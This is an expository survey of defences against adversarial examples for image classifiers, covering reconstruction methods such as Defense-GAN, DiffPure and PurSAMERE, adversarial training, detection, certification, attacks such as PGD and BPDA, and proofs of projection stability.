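# Adversarial defences that combine input reconstruction with adversarial training, detection or certified guarantees

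## Adversarial examples and the main kinds of defence

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The standard case is a photograph with a faint pattern added. The photograph looks the same to a person, but an image classifier that labelled the original correctly now gives the wrong label. Researchers have proposed hundreds of defences. One family uses a model that has learned what clean images look like to reconstruct the input before classification, to try to remove the pattern. Attackers who knew about the reconstruction have often defeated it, so researchers have combined it with other defences or tried to prove limits on what an attacker can still do.

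### What counts as an attack

Write a classifier as f, an image as x and its correct label as y, with every colour value in x scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The attacker adds a perturbation δ and succeeds if

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

Here ε is the perturbation budget and p specifies the norm used to measure the size of a change. A budget is needed because the attacker could otherwise replace the input with a picture of something else. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, call the set of inputs within the budget the threat model. Other authors also use the term for the attacker's goals and knowledge. The goal may be to produce any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular wrong label (a targeted attack).

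Most work measures the attacker's changes to an image with one of two norms. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single colour value, and the l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On CIFAR-10, the field's usual benchmark of small colour images in ten classes, the customary l-infinity budget is 8/255. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move each one by at most eight steps, about 3% of the range. The customary l2 budget on the same images is 0.5. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, the l-infinity budget is usually 4/255. The two CIFAR-10 budgets each allow changes that the other forbids. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and moving every one of them by 8/255 gives an l2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the l2 budget. An l2 attacker can use the whole 0.5 on one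 value and shift it by half its range, which exceeds the l-infinity budget.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses a white-box setting, in which the attacker knows the classifier's architecture and weights and the full details of the defence. If the defence draws random numbers, the attacker knows their distribution but not the values drawn. A black-box attacker can only query the classifier and observe its outputs, but may use them to train a substitute model and attack that.

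The basic white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. A classifier comes with a loss L, a number that is high when the classifier does badly on the correct label, and the gradient of L with respect to the image tells the attacker which way to nudge each colour value to make things worse. PGD repeats the step

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign ∇L(xₜ, y) ),

where α is the step size and Π pulls the result back inside the budget whenever a step has left it. The attacker usually begins from a random point within the budget. An older and weaker attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε and stops.

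Adversarial attacks can severely reduce an undefended network's accuracy. Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah (2025), in *DBLP*, list a standard CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy as 96.4% on clean images and 0% under attack in each of three norms.

### Training, rebuilding, detecting, certifying

Adversarial training shows the model attacked images while it learns. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work uses, a minimum over a maximum:

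min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximization finds the worst perturbation for the current weights θ, and the outer minimization finds weights for which even that perturbation does little harm. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so in practice the trainer runs a few steps of PGD on each batch and then updates the weights on the resulting images. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 within a budget of 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. Their network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, against 95.2% after ordinary training. Its accuracy under attack was 56.1% with FGSM, 50.0% with seven steps of PGD and 45.8% with twenty. Measured robust accuracy therefore depends on the strength of the attack, and even the lowest figure is only an upper estimate of the network's true robust accuracy.

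Scores have risen a good deal since, and the loss of clean accuracy has shrunk but not disappeared. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models from the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinarily trained models. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the robust models averaged 87.5% clean and 53.4% robust accuracy. Their clean accuracy was on average 7.6 points lower than that of ordinary models with the same or a closely related architecture. The most robust model on that list reaches 93.6% clean and 75.3% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the average shortfall in clean accuracy was 17.5 points. Training is also slow, because each seven-step attack adds seven forward and backward passes through the network.

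Reconstruction changes the classifier's input and leaves the classifier unchanged. A function g maps each image to a nearby image that should be clean, and the system outputs f(g(x)) instead of f(x). Because g is trained only on clean images, the defender does not have to guess the attacker's norm or budget and can put the same g in front of an existing classifier. However, every input must go through g at inference, which may take far longer than classification, and the reconstruction loses some detail that the classifier needs.

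A detector is meant to distinguish attacked inputs from clean ones and reject those that look suspicious. The simplest detectors compute a score for each input and reject any that score above a threshold. The system then doesn't need to find the right answer for a damaged image. A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more clean inputs. The system must also still handle the inputs it rejects, which is difficult if it has to act on every camera frame.

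Certification aims to prove that, for a given image, f(x + δ) = y for every δ within the budget, including those that no known attack would find. Interval bound propagation computes bounds on the network's outputs over all allowed inputs and checks that the correct class always scores highest. Randomised smoothing takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) contrast certificates with experimental evidence. A single counterexample inside a certified radius refutes the certificate, whereas one adversarial example does not refute a claim of 60% robust accuracy, since that figure already allows for failures. The main drawback of certification is the computation it requires, and *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial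 Machine Learning* (2025) describes provable defences as often impractical for that reason.

### Defense-GAN: searching for the nearest clean image

*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) reconstructs inputs with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN has a generator G, which turns a short list of random numbers z (the latent code) into an image, and a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. The two networks train against each other until G's images resemble the real ones. Defense-GAN trains G only on clean images, then treats the images G can generate as the full range of possible clean images.

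Given an input x, the defence looks for the entry in the catalogue closest to it:

z* = the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖².

Defense-GAN starts from R random latent codes and improves each by L steps of gradient descent on the squared distance between the generator's output G(z) and the input x. It keeps the best code, z*, and passes G(z*) to the classifier instead of x. If the generator is good enough, it can reproduce a clean image almost unchanged, but it should be unable to reproduce an adversarial pattern, which resembles nothing in the training data. A limit theorem supports the claim about clean images, while the claim about adversarial patterns is a hypothesis.

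Samangouei and colleagues varied the number of search steps, L, on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using ten restarts and a black-box FGSM attack with a large budget of 0.3. Accuracy on clean digits rose from 92.7% at 25 steps to 99.6% at 1,600. Accuracy on attacked digits rose from 79.6% at 25 steps to a peak of 93.3% at 400, then fell to 90.8% at 1,600, because a long enough search begins to reproduce the perturbation along with the digit. The number of restarts had a larger effect, with accuracy on attacked digits at 100 steps rising from 53.3% with one starting point to 94.6% with twenty. With 50 steps and ten restarts, the search took about 0.17 seconds per image on a graphics card of that period, and search time grows in proportion to the number of steps.

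The reconstruction error ‖G(z*) − x‖² can also be used to detect adversarial inputs without extra computation, since a large value suggests that x is not close to a clean image. White-box attacks later reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy on MNIST to 55% with a much smaller l2 budget.

### DiffPure: adding noise and running a diffusion model backwards

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, replaced the GAN with a diffusion model, a generator that learns to turn noise into images by undoing a gradual process of corruption. Time runs from t = 0, a clean image, to t = 1, pure noise. Their method, DiffPure, enters this process part of the way along. It takes the attacked image xₐ and jumps forward to a chosen time t*:

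x(t*) = √α(t*) · xₐ + √(1 − α(t*)) · noise,

where α shrinks from 1 towards 0 as t grows, so that the image fades while the noise comes up. Then it runs the model in reverse from t* to 0. At each small step a neural network estimates which direction leads towards more probable images, the sample moves that way, and the procedure adds a little fresh randomness. The classifier gets whatever comes out at t = 0.

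Two theorems support the design. The first shows that the distributions of attacked and clean images become steadily closer as noise is added, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of difference. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the same inequality holds for any two distributions that go through the same noising, such as images of cats and images of dogs. This is also why t* cannot be large, because enough noise to erase every trace of the attack would also erase the animal in the image. The theorem applies to whole populations of images, but an attacker needs only one image whose perturbation survives.

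The second theorem bounds the distance between the purified image and the clean original. With high probability,

‖x̂(0) − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(e^{2γ} − 1) · C₁ + γ · C₂,

where γ grows with t*, C₁ depends on the dimension and the required confidence, and C₂ on how large the network's direction estimates can get. The attacker's perturbation δ appears on the right at full size, and the other two terms only add to it. So the theorem caps the damage that purification itself can do, without showing that purification removes anything.

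Researchers therefore choose t* by experiment. Nie and colleagues used 0.1 for CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, and 0.15 for ImageNet with perturbations of up to 4/255. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91.0% at t* = 0.075 and 89.0% at 0.1, and it kept falling as t* rose. *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (2022) describes the opposite risk, that too little noise leaves part of the perturbation in the image. It runs several rounds of purification so that later rounds can remove what earlier ones missed.

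DiffPure's original robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.6%, though stronger attacks have since lowered it considerably. In the original experiments, when Nie and colleagues made the reverse process deterministic, robust accuracy dropped to 39.9% while clean accuracy hardly changed. Randomness clearly mattered, but the comparison doesn't show whether it helped remove the perturbation or only made the attack harder to compute, since either effect would raise measured robust accuracy.

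### Attacking a defence that gets in the way of gradients

PGD needs a usable gradient, which reconstructors tend not to provide. Athalye and colleagues call this problem obfuscated gradients and describe three causes. Some defences include an operation with no derivative, such as rounding. Some are random, so a gradient computed for one draw is wrong for the next. Others chain so many computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes during backpropagation, as happens with the L search steps of Defense-GAN. In all three cases, the attack fails even though adversarial examples still exist, so the defence looks stronger than it is.

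For the first cause Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. A reconstructor satisfies g(x) ≈ x by design, since its whole job is to return nearly the same image. Its derivative should then be close to that of a function that does nothing at all. The attacker runs the real reconstructor forwards, computes the classifier's gradient at the reconstructed image, and applies that gradient directly to the original input:

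∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x).

Each step is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps. If the identity function approximates g too poorly, the attacker can replace it with any smooth function that behaves like g, on the backward pass only. Athalye and colleagues tried BPDA on PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to look for the most probable image near the input. The PixelDefend paper had reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, roughly 8/255, and had dismissed end-to-end attacks as too hard to compute. BPDA reduced the accuracy to 9%.

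Expectation over transformation is a way to attack randomised defences. The attacker computes the gradient for many random draws of the defence and follows the average, which works because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients. Nie and colleagues attacked DiffPure with 20 draws per step. They also needed the gradient of the entire reverse process. Computing it would normally fill the computer's memory, so they used the adjoint method, which obtains the gradient by solving a second equation backwards in time.

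AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein, addresses the problem of badly tuned attacks. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size that researchers must choose. AutoAttack's version starts with a step of 2ε and halves it whenever progress stalls, returning to the best point so far. The usual loss is also flawed, because its gradient rounds to zero when a classifier is extremely confident. Multiplying a network's output scores by a large constant can therefore make it look robust. Croce and Hein added a second loss that such rescaling does not affect. AutoAttack runs adaptive PGD with each loss, then an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that works, then Square Attack, which needs no gradients and tries up to 5,000 modifications. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail.

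Croce and Hein ran the package on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and the gap exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models. RobustBench uses it as its standard test. Croce and Hein present it as a minimum test, and it is not tailored to any particular defence. Athalye and colleagues hold that a proper evaluation also needs an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is final and with full knowledge of how it works. They also list signs that an attack is broken and the resulting robust accuracy means little: a one-step attack does better than an iterative one, a black-box attack does better than a white-box one, or an attack with no limit on perturbation size still fails on some images. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis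 showed to be ineffective.

### Why researchers combine them

Each kind of defence fails in a different way. A reconstructor can leave the perturbation in place. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares images before and after purification with DiffPure and finds that they are visibly altered but still adversarial. Adding more noise during purification leads to the opposite failure, in which the output looks clean but no longer shows what the original image did.

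Detectors have trouble with subtle attacks. Samangouei and colleagues found that when ε was very small, Defense-GAN's distance score could not catch attacks without also flagging many clean images. Detectors can also miss large perturbations. Athalye and colleagues found that a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure of how an input sits among its neighbours, missed adversarial examples that the classifier mislabels with high confidence, even when the attacker did not know about the detector.

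Adversarial training fails against attacks other than the one used in training. Nie and colleagues collected published results for one CIFAR-10 architecture trained against three attacks. One of these, a spatial attack, bends the image slightly instead of altering its colours.

| Trained against | Clean | l-infinity, 8/255 | l2, 1.0 | Spatial, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
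| l2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% |
| Spatial | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |

Newer models have the same weakness. Huang and colleagues list four that score between 64% and 71% under l-infinity attack, but at most 33% under l2 attack and 13% under l1 attack. The l1 norm adds up the absolute changes to the input.

In theory, these defences offset one another's weaknesses fairly well. A large perturbation pushes an image far from anything the generator can produce, so a detector has a good chance of catching it, while reconstruction works best on small perturbations. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, a classifier protected by Defense-GAN was 88% accurate under a black-box attack with a perturbation budget of 0.1 and 51% accurate at 0.3. An adversarially trained classifier might withstand whatever perturbation the reconstructor leaves behind, and the reconstructor, which assumes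 no particular norm, might weaken attacks that the classifier never saw in training.

Combining reconstruction with adversarial training may still add little robustness. A reconstructor's mistakes are blurs and invented details, which do not look much like the perturbations the classifier trained on. An attacker with full knowledge of the defence can also treat it as a single system and needs to change only its final output. Athalye and colleagues remark that an ensemble of defences is usually not much stronger than its strongest member. In 2018 they tested PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier and found the combination no more robust than the classifier alone.

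## Proofs about how far a reconstruction moves when its input is attacked

If a defender could prove that no allowed perturbation moves the reconstruction far, they would not have to guess what future attacks will look like. The simplest setting for such a proof is projection, which replaces an input with the nearest point in a set S that represents clean data. S could be the training images or, as in Defense-GAN, all the images a generator can produce.

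Projection stability is a bound on how far the reconstruction can move, that is, on the largest value of

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Distances below are l2 distances except where an l-infinity budget appears.

### A bound from the triangle inequality

The bound depends on three quantities. The clean image x may lie up to η away from the nearest point in S. The attacker moves x by at most ε. The search may return a point up to ξ farther away than the nearest one.

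The clean reconstruction g(x) then lies within η + ξ of x. The attacked image x + δ lies within ε of x and so within η + ε of S, which puts its reconstruction within η + ε + ξ of x + δ. Going from g(x) to x, from x to x + δ, and from there to g(x + δ) gives

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ (η + ξ) + ε + (η + ε + ξ) = 2(ε + η + ξ).

The argument assumes nothing about the shape of S or the number of dimensions. In *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, Bora, Jalal and colleagues (2017) prove a related bound for a harder problem, recovering an image from a small number of random linear measurements. With high probability, their reconstruction differs from the true image by at most six times the image's distance from the generator's range, plus three times the size of the noise and twice the search error. When the whole image is visible, the reconstruction is within 2ε + η + ξ of the clean image by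 the triangle inequality.

To get a certificate, suppose the classifier f gives the same answer everywhere within a distance R of the clean reconstruction. If 2(ε + η + ξ) < R, no allowed perturbation can change the system's answer. Put another way, the system withstands every attack with

ε < R/2 − η − ξ.

One way to find R is through the classifier's Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of certified networks, calls L the worst-case gain. If q is the gap between the classifier's highest score and the runner-up, its answer cannot change within a radius of q/(cL) around the input, where c is a constant that depends on the norm. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) calls this the standard robustness certificate.

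A classifier without a reconstructor withstands every ε below R if its prediction is constant within R of x. For the same R, the certificate above covers less than half that range. The reconstructor can help only because all its outputs lie in S, so the classifier needs to be constant only on the points of S within R of g(x). This can allow a much larger R, depending on how far apart the classes lie within S.

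### Two points on a line

Let S contain two points, 0 and 1, which belong to different classes. A clean input at 0 has η = 0, and the nearest point with a different label is 1 away. With an exact search, the certificate covers every ε below 0.5. It could not cover any ε above 0.5, because a push of more than 0.5 toward 1 sends the reconstruction to 1.

Projection sends an input at 0.49 to 0. A push of 0.02 moves the input to 0.51, which projection sends to 1. Here η = 0.49, ε = 0.02 and ξ = 0, so the bound allows a movement of 2 × 0.51 = 1.02, and the actual movement is 1. With an input closer to the midpoint and a smaller push that still crosses it, the movement is still 1 and the bound can be arbitrarily close to 1, so no factor smaller than 2 works without further assumptions about S.

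The push of 0.02 has grown fifty-fold, and inputs nearer the midpoint give even larger factors, so no Lipschitz constant works for the whole line. Shrinking the attacker's budget ε doesn't fix the bound, because the 2η term remains as ε goes to zero. The certificate for the input at 0.49 covers only ε < 0.01, the distance from that input to the midpoint.

An image can have a large η because it is ambiguous or because the generator models that kind of image badly, and the bound does not distinguish between these cases. Search error has a similar effect. An input at 0.45 is 0.45 from one point and 0.55 from the other, so a search with ξ = 0.1 may return either point even without an attack.

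An attack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 can have an l2 length of 1.74. The bound then allows the reconstruction to move by about 3.5, even with a perfect generator and a perfect search.

### Convex sets and curved sets

A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Projection P onto a closed convex set never increases distance:

‖P(x) − P(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖.

Because the set is convex, the direction from P(x) to x makes an angle of at least 90 degrees with the direction from P(x) to any other point of the set, including P(y). The same holds with x and y exchanged. Writing both facts as inner products and adding them gives ‖P(x) − P(y)‖² ≤ (x − y) · (P(x) − P(y)), and the right-hand side is at most ‖x − y‖ ‖P(x) − P(y)‖. Dividing by ‖P(x) − P(y)‖ gives ‖P(x) − P(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖.

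The bound no longer includes the factor of 2 or η, so an exact projection moves by at most ε however far the image lies from S. A small search error can still shift the result by much more than the error itself. If an input is at distance d from a convex set and the search returns a point in the set at distance d + ξ, that point can be up to √(2dξ + ξ²) from the true projection. With d = 1 and ξ = 0.01, that is about 0.14.

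Clipping colour values to the range from 0 to 1 is a projection onto a convex set. Natural images do not form one, since the average of a cat photograph and a dog photograph is a photograph of neither. In the two-point example, the smallest convex set that contains 0 and 1 is the entire interval between them. Projection onto it leaves 0.49 and 0.51 where they are. The reconstruction is now perfectly stable, but the classifier still has to separate the two inputs itself. (Sparse and low-rank data allow more useful guarantees, which need assumptions of their own.)

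Herbert Federer introduced the condition of positive reach, which many curved sets satisfy. *On hypersurfaces of positive reach, alternating Steiner formulae and Hadwiger's Problem* (2013) describes it as a generalisation of convexity. The reach of a set S is the distance from S to the closest point that has two or more nearest points in S. A circle of radius 1 has reach 1, because its centre is equally far from every point on it. A convex set has infinite reach.

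If S has reach r, and x and y both lie within h of it, with h less than r, then

‖P(x) − P(y)‖ ≤ r/(r − h) · ‖x − y‖.

*Minimax Estimation of Distances on a Surface and Minimax Manifold Learning* (2020) states this form of Federer's theorem. The theorem does not require a smooth surface, and *On the structure of sets with positive reach* (2016) uses it for any compact set of positive reach. For the circle, two nearby inputs can end up twice as far apart if they are halfway to the centre, and ten times as far apart if they are nine-tenths of the way there. The factor approaches 1 as r grows, which recovers the convex case.

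For a clean image within η of S and an attack of size ε, the theorem limits the reconstruction's movement to ε · r/(r − η − ε), provided that η + ε is less than r. With r = 2 and η = ε = 0.5, this bound is 1, compared with 2 from the triangle inequality. The bound also falls to zero as ε does. The two-point set has reach 0.5, and the inputs 0.49 and 0.51 both lie 0.49 from it. The theorem allows the reconstruction to move up to 0.5/0.01 = 50 times as far as the input. The inputs are 0.02 apart, so the limit is 50 × 0.02 = 1, which is exactly how far the reconstruction moves when it jumps from 0 to 1.

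The example also shows that the distance between classes limits the reach of a data set with several classes. If the closest members of two classes are a distance D apart, the point halfway between them has two nearest points in the data set, so the reach is at most D/2.

Even a very stable projection can fail to remove an attack, because it returns any point of S unchanged. Athalye and colleagues first attacked Defense-GAN assuming that it projected perfectly, and constructed adversarial examples within the generator's range. Those examples failed against the actual defence because its imperfect search often did not find them, so they used BPDA instead, which worked.

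### Why searching a generator escapes these theorems

Federer's theorem and the convex result both assume that the reconstructor finds the nearest point, and the triangle-inequality bound assumes a known limit on how much farther away its output is than the nearest point. Gradient descent on a generator's latent code guarantees neither the nearest point nor such a limit. Any point the search finds gives an upper limit on the input's distance from S, so η is easy to bound for a given image. Bounding ξ is much harder, because it requires a proof that no other point in the generator's range is much closer to the input.

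Inverting a generator is intractable in the worst case. *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time* (2019) proves that deciding whether a two-layer generator can produce a given output is NP-complete when the latent code consists of plus and minus ones. A similar four-layer construction covers real-valued codes. *On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models* (2023) strengthens the result, showing that exact inversion takes time exponential in the length of the code if the strong exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture in complexity theory, holds. These proofs use specially built networks, so a trained generator may be easier to invert.

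The positive results need strong assumptions. *A Provably Convergent Scheme for Compressive Sensing under Random Generative Priors* (2018) proves that a gradient descent method reaches the global minimum when the measurements are free of noise and the generator's weights are random, which they are not in a trained generator. *When and How Can Deep Generative Models be Inverted?* (2020) notes that results of this kind need further assumptions and that the problem is generally non-convex.

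Gradient descent can stop at a local minimum, where no small change to the code improves the match. A small change to the image can then send the search to a different minimum, and the reconstruction jumps even if the true nearest point has hardly moved. If a search on the two-point set stops at 1 when the input is 0.1, then ξ = 0.8 and the bound is 1.8, which is uninformative because the two points are only 1 apart.

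Bora and colleagues point out that the range of a generator is also not smooth, because ReLU units put creases in it, and that it can intersect itself. Arbitrarily close to a sharp crease, there are points equally close to both sides. A set with such a crease has reach zero, so Federer's theorem gives no bound.

Bora and colleagues found that the search error seemed to go to zero, and they note that the mismatch remaining after the search gives an upper limit on this error. That limit is useful for one image, but a certificate has to cover every attacked version of the image, including untried ones. Rejecting every input that lies more than τ from its reconstruction would avoid this problem. If the system accepts both a clean image and an attacked version of it, the triangle inequality puts their reconstructions within 2τ + ε of each other, however badly the search performed. The attacker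 can still cause rejections, and τ has to be large enough for ordinary clean images to pass.

### Reconstructors that run in a single pass

An autoencoder reconstructs an image without the search. Its encoder compresses the image into a short code, and its decoder turns the code back into an image. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution, from which the model draws the code. Both networks are fixed chains of layers, so multiplying bounds on how much each layer magnifies a change gives a bound for the whole network. If the decoder has Lipschitz constant a and the encoder's mean has Lipschitz constant b, then decoding the mean instead of a random draw moves the reconstruction by at most ab · ‖δ‖, with no η or ξ term.

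Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, include the random draw. Because two reconstructions of the same image already differ, they ask for the reconstruction to move by at most r with probability greater than p. They fix the encoder's spread in advance, with length s. One of their two bounds then guarantees this for every input and every perturbation shorter than

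√( (1 − p)(r/a)² − 4s² ) / b.

The other bound uses a different tail inequality, and Barrett and colleagues take the larger of the two. The designer chooses every value in the formula before training. To enforce the constants, they keep each weight matrix close to orthonormal, which stops it from stretching its input, and use an activation function that sorts values instead of cutting them off. They then scale every layer by the same factor so that the whole network has the chosen constant.

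Barrett and colleagues tested fully connected VAEs on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Constants between about five and ten were useful. Smaller ones spoiled the reconstructions, and larger ones gave no more robustness than an ordinary VAE has. The experiments used r = 8 and p = 0.5. With s = 0.1, the formula guarantees a radius of about 0.22 if both constants are 5, and about 0.05 if both are 10. These radii are small, since two MNIST images can differ by as much as 28. The guarantee is also weak, because a distance of 8 is equivalent to changing every pixel by 29% of its range, so the reconstruction may not show the same digit. In every case, the strongest attacks they tried needed perturbations larger than the guaranteed radius, which is consistent with the guarantee, but the perturbations were often much larger. They argue that a guarantee made before training may have to be this loose.

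Interval bound propagation tracks ranges of values instead of a single magnification factor. It starts with an interval from x − ε to x + ε for each colour value x, which corresponds to an l-infinity budget of ε. At each linear layer, it calculates the upper limit of an output from the upper limits of inputs with positive weights and the lower limits of those with negative weights. An increasing activation function maps both ends of the interval. The final intervals contain every output the attacker could cause, but usually also many that the attacker could not.

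Condessa and Kolter (2020), in *Provably robust deep generative models*, pushed intervals through a VAE's encoder, its random draw and its decoder. They combined the results into a lower limit on the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which is itself a lower limit on the log-probability that the model gives an image. Every attacked version of the image therefore has a log-probability at least as high as this limit. They then trained the VAE to maximise the limit. On ten MNIST digits, a PGD attack with a budget of 0.1 lowered an ordinary VAE's ELBO from −28.3 to −114.0. After robust training with the same budget, it fell only from −41.3 to −50.1. On CIFAR-10, robust training at 0.1 lowered the ELBO on clean images from −76 to −139, and the certified limit was −297.

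This certificate does not limit how far the reconstruction can move or keep its class from changing. An attack that turns a 7 into a convincing 9 could leave the image just as probable as before. Condessa and Kolter defend against perturbations that make a typical image look improbable, and leave perturbations that make an atypical image look probable to future work.

Xu, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training*, certify the reconstruction error. Their method, CIVET, uses intervals to bound the mean and spread that the encoder could output under attack. It then chooses a box of codes that contains at least 95% of the probability of every Gaussian within those bounds, and passes the box through the decoder. For every allowed perturbation, the reconstruction error has at least a 95% probability of not exceeding the largest error over the box. They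 compared four ways of training a VAE for CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255, using mean squared error, where lower is better.

| Training | Clean error | Error under the stronger of two attacks | Certified error | Minutes to train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0041 | 0.0801 | 0.2098 | 45 |
| Adversarial | 0.0043 | 0.0173 | 0.0760 | 68 |
| Lipschitz, after Barrett and colleagues | 0.0112 | 0.0252 | 0.0267 | 73 |
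| CIVET | 0.0062 | 0.0124 | 0.0153 | 296 |

For the last two methods, the certified error is close to the error that attacks caused, so the proof overstates the worst-case error only slightly. CIVET did better than the Lipschitz VAE in most comparisons, but on MNIST with an attack budget of 0.3 the Lipschitz VAE had the lower certified error, 0.0486 against 0.0507. Adversarial training gave a low error under attack but a high certified error.

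The best figure in the table, a mean squared error of 0.0153, is still too large to protect an ordinary classifier. For a CIFAR-10 image, it corresponds to an l2 distance of about 6.9, far above the customary attack budget of 0.5. Xu and colleagues measure only reconstruction. A certificate for the label would need a classifier that assigns the same label to every image the decoder can produce within that distance.

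Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, measured how far diffusion models move attacked images instead of proving a bound. On CIFAR-10, attacked images started about 1.1 from the clean originals, and the standard diffusion sampler moved them to about 3.6 away. Most of that movement came from the sampler's randomness. When Liu and Wei fixed the random draws, a cloud of perturbed copies of one image shrank from a radius of 1.00 to 0.24, but the centre of the shrunken cloud was some distance from the original.

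This compression correlates with robustness. Liu and Wei varied the amount of noise and attacked each version with the random draws fixed and known. Robust accuracy was 0.1% when purification shrank random perturbations to 55% of their size, 8.6% at 30%, and 35.3% at 20%. These percentages of original size are averages over random directions, whereas a Lipschitz constant describes the worst direction. Liu and Wei's analysis suggests that perturbations pointing along the set of natural images pass through almost unchanged. An attacker can look for those perturbations, so strong average compression does not establish a stability bound.

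### PurSAMERE: a theorem about where the reconstruction lands

Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), in *PurSAMERE*, return to searching, but search among images directly instead of among a generator's codes. Their method uses a denoiser D, a network that estimates the clean image behind a noisy one. For a candidate image x, it adds noise of size σ, denoises the result and measures how far that lands from x:

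R(x; σ) = average of ‖x − D(x + σ · noise)‖² / σ².

R should be low for typical images and higher for attacked ones. PurSAMERE searches for the image with the lowest R within a distance ρ of the input, taking 232 steps as σ falls from 50 to 0.01. Each step first moves uphill by 1.5, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the point where the step began. This method, called sharpness-aware minimisation, steers the search away from narrow minima that may only reflect the network's errors. Hoang and colleagues fix the noise draws in advance, so the same input always gives the same output and an attacker can reproduce it exactly.

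For small σ they show that

R(x; σ) ≈ d + σ² ( ‖∇ log p(x)‖² + 2Δ log p(x) ),

where p is the probability density of the data, d is the number of colour values and Δ adds up the second derivatives. The gradient term is zero at a peak of the density, but also at valleys and saddle points. The second-derivative term is low where the density curves downwards, which favours peaks. Both shrink at the same rate as σ falls, so neither takes over, and in general the minimum of R can lie a little to one side of the peak.

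Their theorem rules this out by assuming that the gradient of the model's log-density is linear throughout a region around the peak, which makes the second-derivative term constant there. It also assumes that this gradient is piecewise linear everywhere, with pieces that do not change with σ and a finite Lipschitz constant, and that it comes from a genuine probability density. Within the region, the log-density must be strongly concave, with curvature at least μ. The peak must also lie at least √d · w from the region's edge, for some w greater than σ. The minimum of R over the points that far inside the region then lies within

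(C/(σμ)) · exp( −(d/8)(w/σ − 1)² )

of the peak, for a constant C that does not depend on σ. As σ goes to zero, this distance vanishes extremely fast.

The theorem's requirement for room around the peak is hard to meet. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, so even at the smallest noise level in the experiments, 0.01, the peak would need to be more than 0.55 from the edge of the region in every direction. The short version of the theorem places the region inside the cube of valid images, where no point is more than 0.5 from the boundary, so its conditions cannot hold at any noise level tested. The formal version drops the cube but still needs a single linear piece of that size. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions are idealised.

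Even when the conditions hold, the theorem implies that the two reconstructions are nearly the same only if the clean and attacked inputs lead the search to the same region and it finds the minimum there both times. Two nearby inputs can lead it to different regions. Hoang and colleagues illustrate R with a density on a line that has equal peaks near 0.25 and 0.75. A downhill search from 0.49 goes to the left peak and one from 0.51 goes to the right, just as in the two-point example. The real search also takes a limited number of steps on a non-convex function, and its allowed area moves with the input, so it may never reach a peak. The triangle inequality gives a bound without any assumptions. Each output lies within ρ of its input, so two outputs differ by at most 2ρ + ε, which is 7 for ρ = 3 and an l2 budget of 1.

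Hoang and colleagues tested PurSAMERE in front of a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on both clean and purified images. With ρ = 3, clean accuracy was 85.7%. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was 84.2% against an attacker who knew only the classifier, and 69.1% against 20 steps of BPDA by an attacker who also knew the purifier and its noise draws. They compare the 69.1% with 39.2% for the best diffusion purifier in an earlier paper's tests. With 200 steps on 1,000 images, robust accuracy was 67.9% at 8/255, 63.9% under l2 attacks of size 1 and 66.9% under l1 attacks of size 12.

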